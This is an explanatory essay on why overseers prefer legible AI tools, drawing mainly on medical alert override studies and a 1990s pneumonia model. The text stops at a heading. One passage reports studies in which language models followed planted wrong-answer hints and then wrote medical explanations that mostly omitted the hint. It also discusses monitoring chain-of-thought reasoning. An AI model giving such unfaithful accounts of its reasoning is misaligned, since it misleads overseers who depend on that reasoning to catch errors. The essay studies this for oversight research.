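# Why overseers choose legible but weaker AI tools, and what that costs oversight

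## What is a legible AI tool, and what does an overseer need from one?

Hospitals, courts and software companies now use computer programs to help make decisions for which a person remains responsible. That person may well prefer a program whose workings they can follow to a more accurate but opaque one, as a US research team did in the 1990s with a model of pneumonia risk. Researchers have studied this preference longest in medicine, mostly through clinical decision support, which is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient.

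A hospital doctor has to decide this evening whether a patient's risk of kidney failure is high enough to need closer monitoring. In this imaginary example, the doctor has two aids. The first is a card that lists five risk factors: age over 70, high blood pressure, diabetes, a recent dose of a drug that can harm the kidneys, and raised creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood). Each one the patient has adds a point, and a patient with three or more points should be monitored more closely. The second is a neural network, a model with millions of numerical settings that a computer has adjusted to fit past patients' records. It takes in this patient's whole record and shows a single number, 0.81. Over many patients, the network is right more often than the card.

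Researchers usually put a figure on this with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one patient who went on to have kidney failure and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the patient whose kidneys failed, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(score of patient with the outcome > score of patient without it) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The card might have an AUC of 0.75 and the network 0.85. Ties lower the card's AUC because it has only six possible totals, so many quite different patients get the same one. The AUC only measures ranking, so a tool could rank patients well and still give estimates that are double everyone's true risk. The AUC also doesn't show which patients the tool gets wrong, which is what the doctor on the ward would most like to know.

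The doctor is the overseer, meaning the person who answers for the decision and can accept, reject or change what the tool proposes. The card is legible, meaning the overseer can see what its output is based on and how the card reaches it. The network is opaque, because the doctor can see the 0.81 but not how the network arrived at it. A hospital could build either aid into its records system. A warning that the system shows unprompted is an alert, and a doctor who dismisses the alert and goes ahead as planned has overridden it. Most alerts are more routine than a kidney prediction. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists flu-shot reminders and drug-interaction warnings, among others.

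*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts a model as a black box if it is too complex for people to understand or if a company keeps it secret. Even a five-item scorecard would therefore be opaque if its owner refused to publish the items.

Legibility helps when the doctor knows something that the tool doesn't. Suppose the laboratory calls to say that it mixed up the creatinine samples. A doctor using the card can take off a point, but one using the network can't tell how much of the 0.81 came from that result. Rudin gives a courtroom example, COMPAS, a proprietary score that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to add that in by hand. Some of them may not know that it is missing, which they would see at once with a transparent score.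 *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) makes the general point for medicine that a clinician who can't tell whether a model's predictors fit medical knowledge also can't tell when to override it.

The demand that a computer justify its advice goes back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued that people would more readily accept such a program if it could explain itself. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a scale from −2 to +2. The demand that a program explain its decisions ranked first (1.42), and the demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last (−0.45). However, more than half of these physicians had signed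 up for a course on medical computing, and none of them was choosing between two real tools. MYCIN, the Stanford program for infectious diseases behind much of this work, could explain its reasoning but never entered routine care. Its builders wrote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that a consultation could have taken half an hour or more.

### Three things that people call legibility

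The card lets the overseer read the whole rule. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, distinguish understanding how a system reaches conclusions in general from understanding which features mattered for one patient. Doctors understand a laboratory test in general, for instance, but can't explain an individual result. The card gives them both kinds of understanding. But a doctor can follow the card perfectly without knowing whether its rule is any good. Nothing on it explains why diabetes gets one point instead of two, or shows whether its designers had studied patients like this one. Longer rules are also harder to follow. Rudin cites the old finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, and COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. Publishing a formula that long would open it to inspection, but a judge could hardly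 follow it during a hearing.

An explanation after the fact leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate method to account for its output. In a toy example from Grote that fits the kidney patient, the doctor sees "25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine levels", and so on, next to the prediction. For images, the usual equivalent is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result.

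Unlike the card, that list of percentages is a simplified explanation of a model. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the network for 90% of patients, the doctor doesn't know whether tonight's patient is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could match its predictions quite well using race, and the "explanation" would then name a factor that the original never used. Saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced the output, but not what the network did with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps supporting "Siberian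 husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

This argument shows that such explanations are incomplete, but not that they are useless. Amann and colleagues think that some of them have value, and describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well using X-rays, but did badly at other hospitals. The model had learned to detect which X-ray machine took the picture, and Mount Sinai used one particular machine for its intensive-care patients. Explanation methods can expose this kind of flaw, but developers reviewing many cases before release are much better placed to spot it than a doctor with one patient and one heat map.

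A language model can also write out its own reasoning. If a doctor gives a system like ChatGPT the kidney patient's notes, it will write a paragraph that weighs the creatinine against the drug dose and ends in a recommendation, and the doctor can follow every sentence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "legibility" in roughly this sense, for whether an unaided person can follow the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. A text could score well on both even if the model didn't reach its answer that way. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning drove the answer, as a separate question from whether the reasoning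 is complete and correct.

Researchers can test this from outside. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. They then added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models picked the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The explanations that left out the hint gave medical arguments for answers that had come from it.

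The same team also blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time, and only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. They deleted from the question each clinical concept that a model had cited, and the answer changed 23.3% of the time. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a diagnosis that rests on five findings may survive the loss of any one of them, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the finding played no part. Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers changed less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%) and suspect that the models used shortcuts, but we would also expect this gap if correct answers simply had more support. The hint experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

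Readers may see only a company's summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a summary may drop the hedging and self-correction that readers need to judge how confident the model was.

### What control takes

Suppose the network's 0.81 is wrong and the patient is fine. The doctor's oversight helps only if four conditions are met. The doctor has to pay attention to the output instead of clicking past it at the end of a shift, recognise that it is wrong, and have the authority and time to act on that. The doctor also has to act correctly, because someone who rightly distrusts a number can still replace it with a worse judgement.

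Published frameworks divide this up differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risk. The four steps assume that overseers have such intentions, which may not always be true. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits monitoring more finely, into whether the relevant cues are available, whether the person detects them and whether the person reads them correctly. It then considers whether that person is able to step in and whether stepping in is feasible. In one of its examples, a radiologist uses software that flags bleeding on head scans. The radiologist spots a false alarm, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and changes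 the report.

Legibility directly helps only with recognising the error. A tired doctor may still not look at a readable card, and there may still be no monitored bed free. Legibility also gives some indirect help, because a doctor who can point to the faulty item has a better case to put to a senior colleague, but the colleague can still say no.

Legibility is neither necessary nor sufficient, even for recognising errors. An overseer can check an opaque tool against a repeat blood test as easily as they can check a legible one. Gaube and colleagues list other cues that don't depend on seeing inside the tool, such as valid confidence estimates and disagreement with an outside benchmark.

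That legibility isn't sufficient shows up clearly in programming, where the AI's output is code that anyone with the skill can read line by line. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Out of 71 such tasks:

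- in 65, participants did at least some checking beyond the compulsory check;
- in 40, they checked something specific to what the task required;
- in 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect;
- in 30, they understood what that evidence meant;
- in 26, they went on to fix the defect. They fixed two more by other routes, which makes 28 in all.

Nearly all the participants paid attention, but over half the tasks were still submitted with bugs. In most of these failures, participants decided to check the work but didn't find the right thing to check. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose the refund bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants had to think of that test themselves. These were small exercises with planted bugs, and the share of people who caught them ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so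 the exact proportions won't carry over to other work.

Authority was barely a factor in that experiment because participants could edit the code freely. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice about what happened felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice, and they saw a weaker link between their own actions and the drone's crash. These are self-reported feelings, not measures of performance, but they suggest that the steps aren't fully independent, and that taking away someone's power to act may also weaken their sense of understanding the situation.

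### Why the evidence comes from medicine

Medicine keeps a better record of how people oversee software than most professions do. In a hospital, a named clinician is responsible for the decision, whatever the software recommended. The law on this is unsettled, and Amann and colleagues expected the courts to ultimately decide the legal position of a doctor who follows or overrules an AI tool. Hospital systems can record each alert together with the clinician's response. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes newer software that selects which alerts to show based on clinicians' past overrides.

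Researchers can also check whether the patient's kidneys later failed. Treatment makes this check somewhat less reliable. If an alert prompts the doctor to stop a harmful drug and the kidneys recover, a correct warning will look like a false alarm in the data.

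## When do clinicians accept, override or work around computer alerts?

Most clinical decision support reaches doctors as alerts, and researchers have studied prescription warnings the most. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the warnings used at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. If a doctor there prescribed sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, to a patient already taking tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate, a box would appear with the type of interaction (together the two drugs can make blood pressure drop sharply), often a suggestion about what to do, and a link to a longer reference text. The doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a short list, such as that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had already taken both drugs without trouble. If a combination was life-threatening,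 the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on, while warnings about combinations less serious than the sildenafil example didn't interrupt the doctor.

The rule behind such a box is that the alert fires when a doctor orders a drug the system has paired with one on the patient's medication list. The Boston system had about 5,000 of these rules. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes allergy alerts that work in much the same way at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert fires there if the doctor orders a drug on the patient's allergy list, a drug in the same class as one on the list (codeine for a patient allergic to morphine), or a drug in the same wider allergen group (furosemide, a diuretic, for a patient allergic to the antibiotic Bactrim).

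A doctor can understand a rule-based alert at a glance, and can often see what the rule leaves out. In one Boston hospital's intensive-care units, for instance, the software warned against giving two blood thinners together when the doctor was stopping one to start the other. Clinics in Kenya have tried alerts from a language model, but nearly all the research on overrides concerns rules that any clinician can follow, so opacity doesn't explain why clinicians dismiss those alerts.

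### How often clinicians override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then went through patients' records and judged whether each override made clinical sense. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Both figures vary a great deal by type of alert:

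| What the alert warns about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |
| Drugs and doses unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

These ranges are rough. The review's study-by-study breakdown includes a figure of 12% for kidney alerts, well below the 27% in its summary, and no figure above 84% for interactions. The 0% comes from an intensive-care study with only 15 interaction overrides, and in every one the clinician had given "inaccurate warning" as the reason. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria, so the same percentage may not mean the same thing in different hospitals.

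Reviewers also gave clinicians credit for what they said they would do next, and Slight and colleagues checked whether they did it. They took 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. In 121 of those 338, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, usually with a blood test, but the records showed monitoring in only 43. Counting other kinds of promise too, the team found the right follow-up for 214 overrides, or 43% of the 496. Clinicians who override less often may follow through more often, but a hospital that reads only the stated reasons will overestimate how often clinicians follow up.

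Override rates are mostly high in newer studies. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than 10% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Some rates were lower. Prescribers observed on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).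 At Sanford Health, a US hospital group, clinicians overrode only 37% of alerts about painkillers that a patient's genes made riskier (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*).

Most of the dismissed alerts aren't software faults. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh where 5.1 million drug orders set off 4.4 million alerts and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Four out of five alerts warned about a duplicate drug, and a doctor could set off several of these by making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths. Pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts and found that 246 had fired as the rule intended, and that doctors had been right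 to override 244 of the 307. At least 183 alerts must fall into both groups, so in most of the sample the rule worked as designed and the doctor was still right to override the alert.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

That combination is what we should expect when an alert looks for something rare. Suppose doctors place 1,000 drug orders and 10 of them are dangerous. The alert fires for 90% of dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of safe ones (its specificity). It therefore fires for 9 of the 10 dangerous orders and for 99 of the 990 safe ones. Of those 108 alerts, 9 are real, so the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 9/108, or 8.3%. In general, where p is the share of orders that are dangerous:

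positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the safe orders produces many false alarms. Making the alert more sensitive hardly helps, because even with perfect sensitivity only 10 of 109 alerts (9.2%) would be real. Raising its specificity to 99% would cut the alerts to about 19, nearly half of them real.

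Two doctors could each override 99 of the original 108 alerts, a rate of 92%, with very different results. One reads every alert, dismisses the 99 false alarms and changes the 9 dangerous orders. The other accepts 9 alerts at random without reading any. On average, fewer than one of those 9 will flag a dangerous order (9 × 9/108 = 0.75), so about eight dangerous orders go through.

The share of appropriate overrides isn't a much better measure. A reviewer would approve all 99 of the careful doctor's overrides and about 91 of the careless doctor's, so the careless doctor would score 92%, higher than most of the figures Poly and colleagues collected. To judge oversight, researchers would need to know what share of the real dangers the doctor acted on, which would require reviewing the accepted alerts as well as the overridden ones.

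*Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) covers a Boston hospital's intensive-care units from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used its own software and had tuned the kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. Reviewers judged only 27% of the overrides of those alerts appropriate. The hospital moved to a commercial system in 2015, and in a later study the figure was 87.5%. The figure probably rose because the alerts had become worse, and it doesn't necessarily show that the doctors had improved. The new system produced about five times as many alerts overall, and half of the kidney overrides in the later study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system hadn't flagged. The researchers considered those warnings clinically insignificant.

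A positive predictive value of 8.3% justifies dismissing most alerts after reading them, but not skipping them unread. If reading an alert takes ten seconds, 108 alerts take 18 minutes, which seems worthwhile to catch nine dangerous orders. But those 18 minutes are spread over 108 interruptions, and more than nine times out of ten the doctor finds nothing dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to other tools that interrupt often and rarely with good reason, including coding agents that ask a programmer to approve each command.

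### When overrides do harm

Intensive care is a good place to look for harm from overrides, because patients there receive many risky drugs and staff watch them closely. The 2017 study from Boston took a random sample from 47,449 overridden alerts. In 366 sampled cases where the patient received the drug after the override, the medication caused seven injuries. The risk was higher after inappropriate overrides, but seven cases are too few to say how much higher.

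The later study at the same hospital followed patients in six units in 2016 and 2017. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know those judgments, found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Researchers, including Masud and colleagues, still cite this sixfold difference.

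Some of that difference may come from how the team defined its terms. Most of the interaction alerts in the sample warned about drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that can lead to dangerous rhythms if it gets too long. The pharmacists considered the patient's starting QT interval when they judged whether an override was appropriate. The other reviewers then counted a reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, and long QT intervals made up 36 of the 56 events. A patient who started close to that limit was therefore more likely both to have an "inappropriate" override and to cross the limit. The analysis adjusted for age, sex and overall severity of illness, but not for the starting interval. Reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definitely due to the drug.

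Even so, the warning matters for patients who start close to the limit. One patient in the study arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds. A clinician overrode an alert and ordered trazodone, an antidepressant, alongside the patient's HIV drug. The patient, who was also receiving another new drug for agitation, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers judged that the override might have contributed.

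Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied warnings about high doses, again in intensive care. Clinicians overrode 93% of them, most often for insulin, and reviewers agreed with almost 90% of those decisions. Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm in this study too. So clinicians in these units were usually right to override, but much of the risk came from the minority of cases where they were wrong.

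### Overload and desensitisation

The usual explanation for the wrong overrides is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts become less responsive, even to the ones that matter. Few researchers have specified how to recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure. That review used the number of alerts, the supposed cause of fatigue, to measure fatigue itself. Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians initially respond appropriately, then looking for a large and lasting fall in that rate.

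Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. Overload means that clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. Desensitisation means that they respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it. The two could operate together, but they call for different remedies. Hospitals should send fewer uninformative alerts to address overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look to address desensitisation.

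The team used records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five. If overload was the problem, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share.

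The likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder fell by 30% with each extra reminder per visit, but did not change with the number of patients or visits. The 30% is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance fell by another 10% when the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year rose by five percentage points.

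To test for desensitisation, the team tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders from the month of their launch. Desensitisation would have made acceptance peak early and then decline, but the team found no such pattern.

The overload finding is stronger than the desensitisation finding, but it comes from comparing clinicians who weren't assigned to see more or fewer reminders. Those who saw more per visit may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with a simple overload explanation. Desensitisation was tested on only six new reminders, and the clinicians, who already saw thousands a year, could have grown numb to reminders before the new ones arrived. The drug alerts provided little evidence on either question because clinicians accepted fewer than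 1% of them, leaving almost no room for the rate to fall.

An earlier experiment, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts about a clinical trial that was recruiting patients. Their response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues put the starting rate at about 50% and describe the decline as weekly, but a fall of 2.7% every week would have taken 50% down to about 19%, so the periods were probably longer. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, which suggests that some physicians kept answering the alert after they had stopped acting on it. A recruitment alert may be of little benefit to the patient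 being seen, which could be why physicians lost interest in these alerts but not in the New York reminders.

Doctors describe both mechanisms. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some no longer noticed alerts. Others recognised them by a keyword or colour and dismissed them without reading the rest, which one compared to "whack-a-mole". One doctor described going back to clicking through everything after enough time without a mistake. Some alerts that doctors quickly overrode were still useful because they prompted a moment's thought, but a hospital's log would record those overrides in the same way as reflexive clicks.

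*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* provides some evidence, from records of what physicians did, that their responses became more habitual and leaned further towards dismissal as they saw more alerts. The habit is inferred from repeated actions, since the records couldn't show what physicians were thinking.

Ray and colleagues suggest another way to look for fatigue. Tired clinicians should dismiss all kinds of alerts at similar rates, whereas clinicians who underestimate one particular danger should dismiss mainly the alerts about that danger. In Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they could often predict an alert and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. This looks a lot like fatigue, but the override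 rates would also be similar if alerts about anaphylaxis were false as often as alerts about itching, and the team didn't review individual overrides to check.

### An alert that doctors could hardly refuse

If clinicians dismiss alerts by reflex, a hospital could make alerts harder to dismiss. Two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tried this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians between August 2006 and February 2007. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim). PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) explains that this combination can cause severe bleeding. Some clinicians got an alert that nearly blocked the combination, and the rest got the hospitals' standard practice.

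The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. The near-block produced that response for 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the other group. However, the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients in the near-block group had to wait for drugs they needed immediately (the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for the other two). The hospitals then abandoned the alert.

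The main result is a count of orders rather than bleeds, so we can't tell from it whether the alert prevented more harm than the delays caused. "Desired" was also a generous label, since it covered any order the clinician gave up, including orders the patient needed. When a doctor knows something the rule doesn't take into account, overriding an ordinary alert takes a few seconds, but a block can keep the patient from getting a treatment. The primary care practices in Boston reserved their own hard stop for life-threatening pairs, where good reasons to go ahead should be rarest.

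### Going round the check

When software blocks an action, people may use a workaround instead of doing what the designers intended. A workaround gets the job done by avoiding the check without openly rejecting it. The best evidence on workarounds comes from nurses who scan barcodes. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans one code on the package and another on the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the drug, patient, dose, route and time are all correct. Like most drug alerts, this check is easy for its user to understand.

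*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes a study of barcode medication systems by the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues, who documented 15 types of workaround. Some nurses, for example, stuck copies of patients' barcodes on a computer cart, and some carried drugs for several patients on one cart after scanning them in advance. A nurse who scans a code on the cart gets a match whichever patient is in the bed, so the system records a successful check even though it never compared the drug with that patient.

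Koppel's team traced the workarounds to 31 causes, most of them flaws in how the process was designed. Some drugs had no barcode, several barcodes, or one under a label where the scanner couldn't read it. Some patients had no barcode either. A nurse giving a drug through a drip at night might have to wake the patient to reach the wristband. The team recommended that hospitals change their procedures so that following the rule is easier than breaking it. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists many of the same obstacles, including missing barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with how nurses work.

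Estimates of how often nurses override or work around barcode systems depend on how researchers measure it. Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* reports that nurses in Koppel's five US hospitals, which had nearly 308,000 drug administrations on record, overrode barcode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes a study in four Dutch hospitals, where observers watched nurses without revealing what they were looking for. Patient Safety Solutions, a US consultancy, reports that 62.7% of almost 6,000 administrations in that study involved at least one workaround. The two studies counted different things, since the Dutch one included any informal departure from normal procedure. But overrides leave a record and many workarounds don't, so observers at the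 bedside will see workarounds that aren't in the logs.

Doctors also work around checks. In Riyadh, the software required a reason for every override, and for 38% of overrides doctors chose the menu option for having selected no reason. The next prompt invited them to explain in their own words, but 68% of the 13,461 entries they typed were nonsense, such as "S" or "CCCC". The prompt added a step to every override and gave the hospital almost no information.

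### What gets an alert accepted

Clinicians accept more alerts when the alerts are more often right. The Boston primary care practices had spent years pruning false alarms, and clinicians there overrode 60% of interaction alerts, compared with 92% in Medina. In the hospital's intensive-care units in 2016 and 2017, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but more than 80% of every other type in the study. The researchers thought clinicians accepted the alerts about older patients because they were the most specific to the patient. Clinicians had overridden 87% of alerts in this category under the hospital's earlier system, so they were not simply more willing to accept warnings about age. Reviewers examined 21 of the few overrides from 2016 and 2017 and judged only three appropriate.

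Timing matters too. Many hospital systems show a reminder as soon as a doctor opens a patient's record, usually for some other purpose. One doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues gave the example of a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation plan, which was important but appeared when the doctor had come to do something else. Others dismissed alerts about tasks they didn't consider part of their role. In New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9% of alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians. At Sanford Health, primary care doctors were more likely than others to override the painkiller alerts, even after the researchers accounted for whether the patient had taken such drugs before.

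The patient's prescription history made the largest difference. The Sanford alerts fired when a doctor ordered ibuprofen or a similar drug for someone whose genes slow its breakdown, which can let the drug build up and cause side effects. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of the alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs. They accepted 70.8% if the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25.1% if it was more recent. Massmann and colleagues chose the 409-day cut-off after looking at the data, so it may well be different at another hospital. The pattern makes sense because a patient who took ibuprofen last month without trouble gives the doctor evidence that the gene test can't provide. However, some side effects, such as stomach bleeding, may only appear after long use at high doses.

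Hospitals could use the same kind of history to remove alerts before anyone sees them. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital could drop between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts by checking whether the patient had already tolerated the drug. The lower figure is safer because it covers patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. People can develop an allergy to a drug they once took without trouble, so a prescription from before that record is weaker evidence.

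A high acceptance rate can also include doctors who didn't read the alert. The Sanford alert removed the painkiller from the order by default. The most common result, at 43% of all responses, was that the patient got neither that drug nor a replacement. Some doctors may have decided the patient didn't need a painkiller. But a doctor who clicked through without reading could have produced the same result, and the study would have counted it as acceptance.

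## Do overseers really choose the tool they can understand over the more accurate one?

Clinicians rarely choose the alerts they receive, so we can't tell from their overrides which tool they would have picked. Whoever builds or buys the software usually makes that choice. In the best-known case of giving up accuracy for legibility, researchers made the choice.

### The pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks ranked patients by risk most accurately. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each patient characteristic. On another dataset the gap was only about 0.02. The networks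 were strong candidates for a planned clinical trial, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Their worry came from another method they were testing, which produces readable if-then rules. It had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Any doctor would find this backwards, but it was true of the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

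In an invented example, 20% of patients with both conditions would die if they stayed at home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. For patients with both conditions, the hospital records contain only the 5% rate, because hardly any doctor sent them home.

risk that the model learns = P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually get) = 5%

risk that the doctor needs = P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

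The model would rank a patient with asthma as safer than average and suggest treatment at home, removing the intensive care that had kept the risk at 5%. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because those with asthma went to intensive care too. A model that treats asthma as protective therefore gets a better AUC than one that treats it as dangerous. Some of the networks' lead could have come from learning patterns like this more thoroughly. If so, the AUCs overstate what the trial gave up.

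The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma field. But they were put off because they couldn't see what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

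The team could have probed the networks from outside by changing "pregnant" from no to yes in a set of patient records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. That test works for any danger somebody has already thought of, but a doctor reading a list of weights can also notice an odd one without looking for it.

But someone still has to inspect a legible model to find its problems. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of legible model, which graphs how risk changes with each characteristic, to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients got earlier and more aggressive care too. The 1990s project hadn't recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, even though it had readable models of its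 own.

I wouldn't generalise from this case to doctors on a ward.

 The people choosing had the whole model in front of them, medical experts to consult and no patient waiting.

### What clinicians say they want

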